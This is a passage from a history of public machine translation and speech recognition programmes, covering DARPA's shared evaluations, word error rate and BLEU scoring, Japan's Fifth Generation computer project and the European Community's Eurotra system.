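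The instruction "Remove dust cap and drain plug" has two readings. The mechanic removes both parts if "drain" is a noun, but removes the cap and drains the plug if it is a verb. The program ruled out the second reading because its dictionary did not list a plug as something one can drain. But it could not always tell how to translate "valve". French has several words for valves, including *clapet*, *robinet* and *soupape*, and the right one depends on the type. A manual might name a "hydraulic filter bypass valve" in one sentence and call it "this valve" in the next. The program handled one sentence at a time, so it could not use the first sentence to identify the valve in the second.

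By 1981 the aviation system produced no translation for between 20% and 40% of sentences. The lower figure was no worse than Météo's, but unlike with Météo, a human had to revise the sentences it did translate, so the Translation Bureau was paying for both a computer and a translator to process the same text. An independent evaluation in 1980 concluded that the system could not become cost-effective in the near term. The Bureau stopped paying and the group broke up. Isabelle and Bourbeau object that the system had translated only about 100,000 words, too few for a definitive judgement of its methods. Their objection is fair, but the Bureau's decision was reasonable because it needed translated manuals.

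### A test that sponsors could trust

The Air Force and the Commission could count pages and users, but neither had a standard way to measure whether machine translation was getting better. In 1993, Pigott still regretted the lack of a method that evaluators could repeat at regular intervals. By then the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, had been using such a method for several years in the neighbouring field of speech recognition.

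In 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC, attacked speech recognition in a published letter, likening most of its researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that they built systems and showed them off without learning anything reliable. DARPA still funded a five-year speech program from 1971. By the end, one system had roughly met the target, but the teams had worked on different tasks with different restrictions on what a speaker could say, so it was hard to tell whose methods were better. DARPA did not fund a successor right away.

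In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, built a new speech program around shared tests. Competing teams worked on the same data, and an outside body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored them all by the same measure. Each round had five steps.

1. The teams received common data. For one of the first tests, 160 people read aloud more than 21,000 sentences about naval ships, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Every team had the recordings and the correct transcripts to develop its system with.

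2. NIST kept some recordings back. On the test date it sent all the teams the sound without the transcripts, and they had to return their systems' output by a deadline.

3. A program compared each output with the correct transcript and calculated the word error rate:

   word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker said "show the ships near the port" and the system printed "show ships near to the sport", it missed the first "the", added "to" and got "port" wrong. That makes three errors in six words, or 50%.

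4. NIST published everyone's scores, and the teams met to explain how their systems worked. A team that had done badly could copy the winner's method before the next round.

5. DARPA used the results in deciding what to fund and how hard to make the next task. The tests moved on from naval sentences to newspaper articles, then to broadcast news and telephone calls. In a translation program that started in 2005, DARPA made the link to money explicit by setting yearly targets that teams had to meet to continue.

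The cycle addressed Pierce's complaint. A team could not choose its own test sentences, as Garvin had in 1954, and a sponsor could see whether the number had gone down without understanding the method. The computational linguist Kenneth Church has since argued that no other kind of language program could have won American funding at the time. That is hard to prove, because DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative was already bringing new money into the field. But the tests help explain why the funding lasted, since each round gave the program manager results to show his superiors.

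### Error rates and the data behind them

Telephone conversation was one of the hardest tasks for speech recognition. For a collection called Switchboard, Texas Instruments recorded about 2,400 calls between strangers, who interrupted each other, mumbled and left sentences unfinished. IBM's system had a word error rate of 43% on this kind of speech in 1995. IBM cut it to 15.2% by 2004, 8.0% by 2015 and 5.5% by 2017, when estimates for professional human transcribers ranged from about 5% to 6%. The test recordings changed in the early years, so the first figure is only roughly comparable with the last.

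DARPA's program accounts for only part of the fall. Its regular tests on telephone speech ended in the 2000s, and much of the later improvement came from neural networks and faster computers. But the researchers behind those gains still measured them on calls NIST had selected for a test in 2000.

They could do so because someone had kept the data and made it available. In 1992 DARPA provided the initial funding for the Linguistic Data Consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania. Universities, companies and government laboratories pay a membership fee and receive recordings, transcripts and texts that few of them could afford to collect alone. The consortium also handles permissions and licences. It still operates more than thirty years later, and is one of the clearest examples of a public language program leaving behind something that others used.

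### Scoring translation automatically

Speech recognition suits this kind of test because a recording normally has one correct transcript. A sentence can have many good translations, so when DARPA extended its tests to translation in 1992, it had to pay people to judge the output. IBM entered a statistical system called Candide. Hutchins writes that its developers took their methods from speech recognition and applied them to the French and English records of the Canadian parliament.

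The 1993 round compared Candide and Systran on French-to-English translation. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges gave Candide 0.58 for fluency and Systran 0.54. Systran led 0.74 to 0.67 on adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content came through. Human translators scored above 0.8 on both. Candide, which had learned from parliamentary records, was already close to Systran, which had some 25 years of hand-written rules.

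Human judges were too slow and expensive for a team that wanted to try out a change every day. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM, partly with DARPA money, published an automatic score called BLEU. It counts how many of the machine's words also occur in a human translation of the same text, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. In its usual form, with one human translation to compare against, the score is

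BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on. B is a penalty for leaving things out. It equals 1 if the machine's version is at least as long as the human one, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the human version and c that of the machine's.

Suppose the human translation is "The committee will meet again on Monday morning" and the machine leaves out "again". All seven of its words match, as do five of its six two-word runs, three of its five three-word runs and one of its four four-word runs. The penalty for being one word short is e^(1 − 8/7), or about 0.87, so

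BLEU ≈ 0.87 × (1 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52

BLEU is meant for whole documents, where such accidents partly average out and where it often ranked systems in much the same order as human judges. NIST adopted it for yearly translation tests. Google entered in 2005 and came first in translating both Arabic and Chinese into English. It opened a statistical translation service to the public the next year, and in 2007 it dropped Systran, which it had been using for most other languages.

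### Working for the score

The main objection to shared tests is that teams end up working to raise the score instead of improving what it is supposed to measure. A worse translation can get a higher BLEU score. If a second machine translates the same sentence as "The committee will meet again on Tuesday morning", it gets the day wrong but scores about 0.71, well above the 0.52 of the version that only omitted "again".

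This was also a practical problem, because from 2003 many teams had their computers automatically adjust a system's settings to maximise its BLEU score on practice data. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh compared BLEU with human judgements and found that BLEU seriously underrated Systran against statistical systems. Systran's wording matched the human translations less often, even where readers thought it was good.

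Defenders of the tests reply that fresh, hidden data makes it hard to improve a score without improving the system, and that a flawed measure everyone can inspect is better than each team's opinion of its own work. The first argument is strong for word error rate, where a lower score nearly always means a better transcript, but weaker for BLEU, because a system can match more words on unseen text and still get the day wrong. The sponsors therefore had to keep checking the score against human judgments. In its 2005 program, DARPA paid editors to make the fewest changes needed to give each machine translation the same meaning as a human one, and judged the teams by the number of changes.

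## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

The Strategic Computing Initiative, which brought new money into American speech research in the 1980s, was partly a reaction to Japan. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan for a fifth generation of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and converse with users in ordinary language. Engineers had distinguished earlier generations by their components, from vacuum tubes through transistors to ever denser chips, rather than by what the computers could do.

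The plan came from a committee at the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body supported by government and industry. Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and its members included other professors, government scientists and managers from Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and several of their rivals. In JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), the committee listed 26 research themes, starting with machine translation. It aimed to have prototypes by 1990 and expected the computers, along with portable machines that translated between several languages, to be in wide use during the following decade.

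The committee's reasons were largely economic. Japan had little farmland and almost no oil, but it had an educated workforce, so the committee wanted the country to treat information as a resource comparable to food and energy. Japanese factories were already efficient, while farms, offices and public services lagged. The committee hoped computers able to handle Japanese naturally would make office work more productive. It also thought Japan had imitated others for long enough, saying "we no longer need chase the more developed countries".

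### Facts, rules and questions

In most programming languages, a programmer has to spell out the steps by which the computer reaches an answer. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer looks for a way to derive the answer from them. The Japanese researchers started with Prolog, the best-known language of this type. Three lines are enough to show how it works:

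```
parent(hana, kenji).
parent(kenji, yuki).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first line means that Hana is Kenji's parent, and the second that Kenji is Yuki's. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user asks for a grandchild of Hana. Neither fact gives the answer by itself, so the computer applies the rule with Hana as X. It looks for a child of Hana and finds Kenji, then looks for a child of Kenji and finds Yuki. That makes three logical inferences, one for applying the rule and one for each fact. The planners measured the speed of their machines in logical inferences per second.

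Prolog had grown out of research on machine translation, and grammar rules fit it well. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the project's research, gives an example in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987). The rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase becomes, in simplified form:

```
sentence(A, C) :- noun_phrase(A, B), verb_phrase(B, C).
```

Here A is the text to analyse, B is what remains after the noun phrase, and C is what remains after the verb phrase. For "The bank is closed", A is the whole sentence, B is "is closed", and C is empty, so the computer accepts the sentence. A linguist could write the grammar and dictionary in this form and let Prolog analyse the text, without anyone building a separate program to do it.

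By 1987 Fuchi's colleagues had a method that analysed a 21-word English sentence in 1.75 seconds, compared with nearly two minutes for an earlier method. But it found five grammatical analyses of that sentence, and the grammar provided no way to choose the right one. Human readers choose by knowing what the sentence is about, and people would have had to write that knowledge into a rule-based system too.

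### A machine built for logic

A computer searching through thousands of rules may follow many wrong paths before it finds an answer, so the committee wanted large numbers of processors to search at once. Koichi Furukawa, one of the planners, later described the target as a prototype with about a thousand processors that would perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second, in a summary relayed in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993).

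Prolog was a poor language for a parallel machine. It works through its goals one after another, and when a goal fails, it goes back and tries a different rule. Processors working in parallel would repeatedly have to undo work based on one another's failed choices. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, therefore designed a simpler language called Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of KL1, the project's main programming language. A KL1 rule can start with a test, called a guard. Once a rule passes its test, the computer commits to it and drops the alternatives. A step that needs a result from another processor waits until the result arrives.

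Furukawa considers Ueda's language the project's most important achievement, because it let one group design hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in KL1. But to run logic programs on parallel machines, the researchers gave up some of what made logic programming attractive. If Kenji had a second child, Prolog could go back and find that grandchild too. A KL1 program would stop after finding one grandchild unless the programmer had written extra code to collect them all.

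The project also had manufacturers build new processors suited to KL1 rather than buying ordinary ones. This would be worthwhile only if the special machines stayed well ahead of ordinary microprocessors, which other companies were improving every year for a much larger market.

### Borrowed engineers and 54 billion yen

In 1982 MITI and the manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to carry out the plan. Most of its researchers were young engineers on loan from the companies, which expected them back after a few years. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts their number at around 100, while Michard (1992) writes that the laboratory grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including some foreign visitors. The arrangement suited a country where people rarely changed employers, as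 Odagiri and colleagues (1997) point out in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*. Companies could lend engineers without losing them, and ICOT could get experienced staff it could not easily have hired.

The work had three stages. From 1982 to 1984 the researchers developed basic tools, including a single-processor workstation for logic programming. From 1985 to 1988 they built parts of the larger system, and from 1989 they assembled the whole prototype. ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one. MITI extended the last stage by a year, so the project ran for eleven years and ended in March 1993.

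Furukawa gives budgets of about 8 billion yen for the first stage, 22 billion for the second, 21 billion for the first three years of the third, and 3.6 billion for the extra year. The total is 54.6 billion yen, which he rounds to about 54 billion. Ishikawa gives 54.15 billion. The encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* gives a little under 57 billion yen for 1982 to 1994. This longer period includes a follow-on project that started in April 1993, which probably explains most of the difference.

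The dollar figures differ much more. Ishikawa converts at 130 yen to the dollar to get $416.54 million, while the encyclopedia's $320 million implies a rate of about 178. Neither is exactly wrong, because the yen roughly doubled in value during the project, from about 250 to the dollar in 1982 to about 127 in 1992. Converting each stage at the average rate for its years gives roughly $340 million. The figure of 54 billion yen is safer to use, though it covers only the ministry's spending.

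### What happened to ordinary language

The researchers narrowed their language goals during the project. According to the official evaluation committee's *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (Fifth Generation Computer Project: Final Evaluation Report, 1993), the researchers found that a computer would need enormous background knowledge to treat speech and images as more than numerical data. From the middle stage on, they concentrated on written language and on general methods for representing knowledge. The evaluators acknowledged that the project never produced a working interface.

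Machine translation, the first theme on the 1981 list, also dropped out of the project. By 1987 Fuchi described it as a likely future use of the technology and wrote that the project "does not directly include machine translation". ICOT's researchers were working instead on DUALS, an experimental system meant to understand connected text rather than single sentences. They also produced general tools for analysing Japanese. One of their ideas led to the Japan Electronic Dictionary Research Institute, a separate organisation that Fuchi called a sister project. It set out to compile the large machine-readable dictionaries that future translation systems would need.

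Another part of the Japanese government, the Science and Technology Agency, was already funding machine translation. Its Mu project ran from 1982 to 1986 under Makoto Nagao of Kyoto University, who had also sat on Moto-oka's committee. Nagao's team used hand-written rules and ordinary computers to translate abstracts of scientific papers between Japanese and English. The government's science information centre, which handled many such abstracts, took part and later developed the system for its own use.

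The Mu project's aims were much more modest than ICOT's, but its developers knew from the start what kind of text they had to translate and who would need the translations. This had also helped make weather bulletins manageable in Canada. In 1993, the official evaluators drew a similar lesson from the commercial translation systems that Japanese companies had developed in the 1980s. The companies had expected rapid progress, but with the methods available, their systems worked only on a restricted subject.

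### Fast machines without customers

The manufacturers built five models of the parallel inference machine, with more than 1,000 processors in total. One with 512 processors reached a peak of 156 million logical inferences per second, and another with 256 reached 153 million. The evaluators gave the original target as 100 million and judged that the machines had comfortably exceeded it. In Furukawa's account of the plan, the target was 100 million to 1 billion, so both machines were near the bottom of the range. They were still about a hundred times as fast as a general-purpose mainframe at logical inference.

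ICOT's machines did well on useful programs too. Peak speed is a poor guide to how fast such programs run, because they often spend much of their time passing data between processors. A program that simulated electronic circuits ran 166 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, and a program that proved theorems ran more than 200 times as fast. The theorem prover also settled some open questions in algebra.

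ICOT built about twenty experimental applications. One compared protein sequences, another played Go, and a third, HELIC-II, worked on criminal cases. Given the facts of a new case, HELIC-II applied the written law, searched for similar past judgments, and listed the ways a court might apply the law. The first version of its reasoning module took about nine person-months to write. The evaluators thought this was remarkably quick and credited the project's tools.

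But these applications were all demonstrations. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University and Howard Shrobe, who surveyed the project in the early 1990s, found that nobody had put them into regular use. They concluded that the manufacturers had become disenchanted partly for this reason and partly because ICOT insisted on a programming language outside the mainstream. The manufacturers' customers already had many programs in other languages, and ICOT could not show an application useful enough to justify starting over.

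MITI had run into this problem before. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes a 1976 to 1981 project in which 17 Japanese companies received 7.5 billion yen to develop tools for producing software. The companies chose PL/I as their programming language, partly because it seemed neutral between business and engineering. Few programmers used it for ordinary applications, and by the time the tools were finished, the industry had adopted a different way of working. The ministry's joint hardware projects had a much better record, probably because the companies were catching up with existing products.

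The follow-on project was a tacit admission that the special hardware had been a mistake, or at least a barrier. MITI had decided in 1992 to give ICOT's software away, but hardly anyone outside the project had a machine that could run the larger programs properly. From 1993 a smaller team spent two years adapting KL1 to ordinary Unix computers. Two of the original parallel machines are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

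### The foreign researchers' verdicts

In June 1992, as the prototype neared completion, several foreign researchers wrote evaluations. The most enthusiastic was Wolfgang Bibel of the Technical University of Darmstadt. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he judged the project "an outstanding success" because ICOT had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. This fairly describes what ICOT built, but leaves open whether anyone else would benefit from such a framework.

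Ehud Shapiro (1992), whose language Concurrent Prolog had influenced KL1, thought that ICOT had reached its technical goals and raised Japan's standing. He had also hoped that by 1992 logic programming would have proved superior beyond doubt and commercial applications would be well on their way, but neither had happened. ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. Shapiro blamed this partly on a lack of time, but mostly on the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had developed the applications. He wanted people who needed an application to develop it themselves. The official evaluators unintentionally confirm his diagnosis when they explain that ICOT built the applications mainly to test the technology.

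Evan Tick of the University of Oregon, who had worked at ICOT for a year, was more interested in its people. He writes in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that before ICOT, Japanese corporate researchers seldom discussed their work with engineers from other companies, and many had no email. At ICOT they talked to engineers from other companies, used email, published abroad, and earned an unusually large number of doctorates. Some became professors, and several left the companies that had sent them, apparently to their employers' surprise. Tick admits that he has no systematic evidence for the benefits. Odagiri and colleagues partly support him, since they consider the spread of knowledge beyond ICOT the project's most important effect, but they doubt that the project is a good model for later ones.

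Tick was less sure about the hardware. He mentioned the criticism that ICOT had naively tried to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors when Japanese companies had little experience designing them. The special machines gave the companies some practice, but he suspected that a more conventional design could have done the same.

Few of these people were outsiders. The proceedings of the 1981 conference, published as Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (1981), contain invited lectures by Feigenbaum, Bibel and Philip Treleaven of University College London, all of whom later assessed the project. Gilles Kahn of the French institute INRIA, whom the official evaluators quote praising the project, also gave a lecture. Bibel acknowledges having shared Fuchi's vision since 1979. These ties do not make the assessments wrong, and few other people knew the technology well enough to judge it. But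 Shapiro and Feigenbaum had strong reasons to want logic programming to succeed, which makes their criticisms more convincing than Bibel's praise.

### Whether MITI wanted commercial success

The project's strongest defenders reject commercial success as a measure of it. In *Japan's technology policy* (1996), Nakamura and Shibuya maintain that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". They argue that MITI wanted to fund basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that it succeeded.

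Early records offer some support for this. Furukawa recalls officials discussing a shift from catching up with foreign technology to contributing to science worldwide. Foreign governments had accused Japan of living off other countries' research, and an open, risky project was a good answer to that charge. ICOT published its results, welcomed visitors and gave its software away, none of which would make sense for a ministry trying to keep an advantage for Japanese companies.

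But the founding report does not support the word "never". Moto-oka's committee listed "to meet international competition" as one of the new computers' roles, in the same heading as international cooperation. The committee also expected the project to help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology and to give the country "a means of bargaining power". JIPDEC followed in March 1982 with a detailed plan, *第5世代のコンピュータ研究開発計画* (Fifth Generation Computer Research and Development Plan), for a computer to be in practical use in the 1990s.

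Nakamura and Shibuya are right that MITI had promised only a prototype by the end of the project, so not having a product in 1992 was not in itself a failure. But the planners had expected their computers to spread through offices, schools and hospitals over the rest of the decade. Judged by the goals they set in 1981, they succeeded with parallel hardware and international research, failed with conversation and translation, and were wrong about what people would use in the 1990s.

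### The programs that Japan provoked

The project's announcement had far more effect abroad than its machines. Japanese companies had recently caught up with American ones in some kinds of chips and computers, and many Western observers credited MITI's joint research projects. In *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, Tim Ray (1993) recalls the fear that Japan would now use the same methods to lead in advanced research. He cites a count of about 20 national programs that followed the announcement.

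In the United States, computer and chip companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company in Texas. *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (Hwang, 1992), a Korean assessment of the Fifth Generation project, names MCC among the consortia that Japan's example encouraged. Competitors who did research together risked breaking American antitrust law, and Ray credits private ventures like MCC with getting the law relaxed. MCC's best-known project was Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules that a computer could reason with. In 1987 Fuchi mentioned Cyc as a possible source of the common sense that translation systems lacked.

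DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 as the American military's response to the Fifth Generation project. It organised the programme around three uses: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* traces the Pentagon's interest in "intelligent tanks" to the Japanese plan. Pilots and commanders would have to talk to their machines, which gave DARPA a reason to return to speech recognition.

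The European Commission set up ESPRIT, a program of joint research by companies and universities from several countries, separately from Eurotra, the Community's translation project. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven describes how government delegations came home from Tokyo in 1981 convinced that Japan had found a better way to organise industrial research. Before then, he writes, European companies had hardly any contact with universities in other countries. By 1992 his university was working more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. The change in how researchers worked was real, but Treleaven probably gives Japan too much credit for it, because European officials were also worried about American competition.

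Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which ran for five years from 1983. Ray took part in its official evaluation and quotes the results. Alvey met many of its technical targets, widened Britain's research base, and brought companies and universities into regular contact. It also produced the Alvey Natural Language Tools, a grammar, dictionary and sentence analyser for English that researchers still used in the 1990s. But the government had justified the programme mainly as a way to make British companies more competitive, and it failed to do so. British firms lost market share while it was running, and several major ones came wholly or partly under foreign ownership.

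A research programme could hardly have prevented all of this in five years, and nobody knows how the companies would have done without it. Ray's explanation is that Britain misunderstood what it was copying. In MITI's earlier hardware projects, Japanese companies cooperated on narrow problems, competed fiercely on products, and generally kept anything close to the market to themselves. Alvey's designers expected British companies to share knowledge freely and chose research far from any product. In this respect Alvey was more like the Fifth Generation project, which had not yet produced results, than the hardware projects that had made MITI's reputation.

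## Eurotra, the European Community's translation system

Unlike Alvey and ESPRIT, Eurotra was not a response to Japan. The European Commission asked university researchers to start planning it in 1978. In June 1980, more than a year before the Tokyo conference, it put a proposal to the Council, where ministers from the member states meet. By then the Commission had been developing Systran for over four years.

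The Commission wanted a second system partly because of the number of languages. Under the Community's treaties, every law has to appear in all the official languages, and new member states kept adding more. In the interview *MT in the 1970s and 1980s* (Arnold, des Tombe and Krauwer, 2007), Steven Krauwer of Utrecht University, who led one of the national teams, recalls that the Commission thought Systran too difficult to extend to new language pairs. Sergei Perschke, the Commission official in charge of Eurotra, was more worried about what would replace Systran. In *EUROTRA* (1987), he writes that Systran was still based on Georgetown's technology, that nobody was developing a successor, and that few people in Europe had the skills to do so.

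European researchers also felt some resentment. Oakley (1995), in *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason*, recalls that they thought they could have supplied the Commission's system themselves and believed Europeans should build the tools for European languages. Oakley had chaired a panel that assessed Systran for the Commission in 1991.

Eurotra treated all the official languages equally and spread the work over every member state. This suited a research policy, whereas a translation service would have started with its busiest language pairs. Arnold and Sadler (1992), who had both worked on the project at the University of Essex, acknowledge in *EUROTRA* that Eurotra's approach made a working system harder to build.

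### What the ministers ordered

The ministers approved the programme in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 4 November 1982* (1982). They wanted a system "capable of dealing with all official languages of the Community", of which there were then seven: Danish, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek and Italian. After five and a half years there was to be an "operational system prototype" for one subject and a few kinds of text, which industry could then develop further. The budget was 16 million ECU. (The ECU was the Community's unit of account, which the euro later replaced at one to one.)

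The plan had three phases. The first two years were for specifications and contracts. In the next two years, the teams would write the software and the first grammars, with a vocabulary of about 2,500 entries. In the last eighteen months, they would improve the grammars until they were fit for "pre-operational use" and expand the vocabulary to about 20,000 entries.

Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986 and brought the number of languages to nine. The *Council Decision of 26 November 1986* therefore extended the programme to seven years and raised the budget to 20.5 million ECU. The *Council Decision of 20 June 1989* added another 7 million ECU and set an end date of June 1990. The Community provided 10 million ECU for a follow-up programme that lasted until late 1992.

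The Community's share came to 37.5 million ECU, and the member states also contributed. Arnold and Sadler put total spending for 1985 to 1990 at about 44 million. Adding 2 million for the first phase and a planned 17 million for the follow-up, the total comes to roughly 60 million ECU. This was small compared with ESPRIT, which received about 1,600 million from the Community between 1987 and 1992.

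### One sentence through the system

Eurotra was a rule-based system that translated in three steps: analysis, transfer and generation. To translate "The Council adopted the report" from English into German, it would analyse the English sentence, convert that analysis into a German representation, and generate the German sentence from it.

Analysis uses only knowledge of English. The program first separates the text into words and sentences, then breaks "adopted" into "adopt" and a past-tense ending. It groups the words into phrases, works out that "the Council" is the subject and "the report" the object, and finally builds what the designers called an interface structure. In simplified form, this is

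```
adopt        (time: past)
  argument 1: Council   (singular, definite)
  argument 2: report    (singular, definite)
```

The structure leaves out the word order and keeps the articles and the verb ending only as labels. "The report was adopted by the Council" would produce much the same structure.

Transfer is the only step that involves both languages. Here it only needs to replace "adopt" with *annehmen*, "Council" with *Rat* and "report" with *Bericht*. The rest of the structure stays the same.

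Generation uses only knowledge of German. The German grammar adds the articles in the right cases, puts the verb in the past tense, and moves the prefix *an* of *annehmen* to the end, which gives *Der Rat nahm den Bericht an*. To translate the sentence into French, the system would use the same English analysis with different transfer and generation modules, and produce *Le Conseil a adopté le rapport*.

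Some sentences cannot be translated by swapping words alone. The French for "She has just left" is *Elle vient de partir*, in which the English adverb "just" becomes the main verb. For this, a transfer module needs a special rule to rebuild the sentence's structure.

### Why transfer had to stay small

A system for *n* languages needs *n* analysis modules and *n* generation modules, but *n*(*n* − 1) transfer modules, one from each language into each of the others.

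| Languages | Analysis modules | Generation modules | Transfer modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 72 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 552 |

When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community, their two languages required 30 more transfer modules. The same design would need 552 modules for the European Union's current 24 official languages.

With 20,000 entries in each of 72 modules, the bilingual dictionaries alone would have needed 1.44 million entries. The designers hoped to avoid most of these by treating technical terms as names for concepts that are the same in every language. Perschke (1989), in a second paper called *EUROTRA*, expected about two-thirds of the vocabulary to be such terms. If none of them needed a transfer entry, the total would fall to 480,000.

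The same reasoning applied to grammar. With nine languages, solving a problem once in the analysis of English could save linguists from solving it separately in the transfer to each of the eight target languages. The teams therefore tried to make interface structures as alike as possible across languages. For example, they replaced each language's own tenses with a common description of when an event happened.

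Taken to its conclusion, this would have produced an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is the same for every language, and made transfer unnecessary. Perschke considered an interlingua the obvious solution for a multilingual system, but thought linguistics was nowhere near able to provide one. Eurotra was to approach it gradually. When a team found a case like *vient de*, it usually passed the case to researchers, who looked for a better interface structure, instead of writing a transfer rule straight away. This was sensible research policy, but it left the transfer modules weaker than the rest of the system, as Perschke admitted in 1989.

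### Twelve countries and one formalism

Each national group wrote the analysis and generation modules for its own language, and the transfer modules into it from each of the other eight languages. An average team had about 15 people and split its time equally between research and building the system. Belgium shared the work on Dutch and French with its neighbours, Ireland worked on terminology, and Luxembourg tested software and distributed documents. At its peak the project had more than 200 researchers.

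The teams could not start together, because each government had to sign its own contract with the Commission. The last country joined two and a half years after the first. Each group was supposed to have a very small prototype with about 500 words by February 1987, but only three had fully succeeded.

For the modules to fit together, everyone had to use the same formalism, the notation in which linguists write their rules. In the first formalism, rules changed a sentence's structure one after another, so a linguist had to know what all the earlier rules had done. By early 1985 the project's researchers thought this unworkable for teams so far apart. One central team suggested simpler interface structures that linguists could agree on, even if transfer became more complicated. Another wanted to adopt Lexical Functional Grammar, an existing theory that other researchers were already developing.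 The management rejected both proposals, partly because it wanted to keep transfer simple.

The teams then designed their own formalism, seven years after planning began. They later replaced it with a more elaborate version, while groups in Saarbrücken, Utrecht and Essen built rival prototypes from the same ideas. In 1990 the Commission paid for the design of another formalism, and the follow-up programme included a project on how to move the existing grammars into it.

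Decisions took a long time because the researchers came from such different fields that they often misunderstood each other. They called the problem DTSB, for "different training and scientific background". A group of national representatives met about once a month and settled some linguistic questions by vote. Louis des Tombe of Utrecht was astonished when the group voted that scope, the question of which words a modifier applies to, was not an important problem. Scope distinguishes "your free second cup of coffee" from "your second free cup of coffee", which implies that the first cup was also free.

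The software made all this worse. It ran on Prolog, and the early steps of analysis produced large numbers of possible structures that later steps threw away. According to Arnold and colleagues, linguists sometimes waited hours or days for a test to finish, and they distorted their grammars to make them run faster. As university researchers, they also got no academic credit for writing dictionary entries.

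Perschke conceded that the effort spent on reaching agreement might look excessive, but pointed out that it had created a community of researchers who "speak the same language". That community was a real gain, but the effort was an inefficient way to produce a translation system.

### What the assessors found

The first panel of outside experts, led by Dr Pannenborg, reported in 1987. *Report on the proposal from the Commission to the Council* (Desama, 1990) summarises its findings for the European Parliament. The panel praised the linguistic research but made "scathing criticisms" of the management, and found the software poor and the dictionary work very uneven. It wanted good software and cooperation with industry to take absolute priority, so that companies would get a prototype they could use.

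By 1990 the software and the management had improved. Analysis and transfer modules for texts on telecommunications were working for about 50 of the 72 language pairs, and the dictionaries had nearly 12,000 entries, 8,000 of them in all nine languages. Desama took these figures partly from the programme's leaders. Maegaard, who led the Danish work, reports in *EUROTRA, History and Results* (1995) that the finished project had transfer modules for only about half the pairs. The two may have counted differently, since some modules covered far more than others.

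Desama still concluded that the usable prototype Pannenborg had called for "will not be achieved". At most, companies might be interested in some of the modules for single languages. The Commission had written in a draft that the programme's objectives would be achieved by June 1990. Desama's committee proposed saying instead that the "revised objectives" would be achieved "in the main".

A second panel, under André Danzin, recommended broadening the programme beyond a single system. The follow-up programme did so, and also made the original goal of 72 language pairs conditional. According to CORDIS's *Specific programme (EEC) concerning the preparation of the development*, the system would translate between all nine languages only if experiments with "relayed transfer" succeeded. Otherwise the Commission would settle for a representative selection of pairs. Relayed transfer presumably meant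 translating through a third language, which would need only 16 transfer modules if one language served as the relay for the rest.

Oakley states that Eurotra never built an operational prototype. Arnold and Sadler reply that it built several working research prototypes and had never intended to produce a usable system. They describe the main prototype as slow and limited in vocabulary, but usually correct when it produced a translation. They are right that the ministers had not ordered a commercial product, but the 1982 decision did ask for an operational prototype in a limited field, and Eurotra did not meet that goal. Its only regular users were the linguists building it, while Commission staff continued to use Systran.

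Oakley thinks the choice of participants determined the outcome. Governments nominated university institutes, which were interested in grammar and paid little attention to users, dictionaries or performance tests. He thinks a software company advised by academics could have built a better-engineered system, though not one that translated much better than Systran. He would rather have seen the Commission invest in tools for its human translators. He estimates that if these had nearly doubled output, the Commission might have saved 50 million ECU a year, more than its entire contribution to Eurotra. That is a guess based on well-run translation services in North America, but even a tenth of the saving would have paid for the programme within eight years.

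Eurotra also neglected collections of text, just as IBM was learning to use them for machine translation. Arnold and Sadler believed in 1991 that Europe led Japan and the United States in machine translation research, largely thanks to Eurotra, but they were thinking of rule-based systems. By then the follow-up programme had funded five research projects jointly with industry and other partners, one of which looked at statistical methods.

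### A patent translator and a new profession

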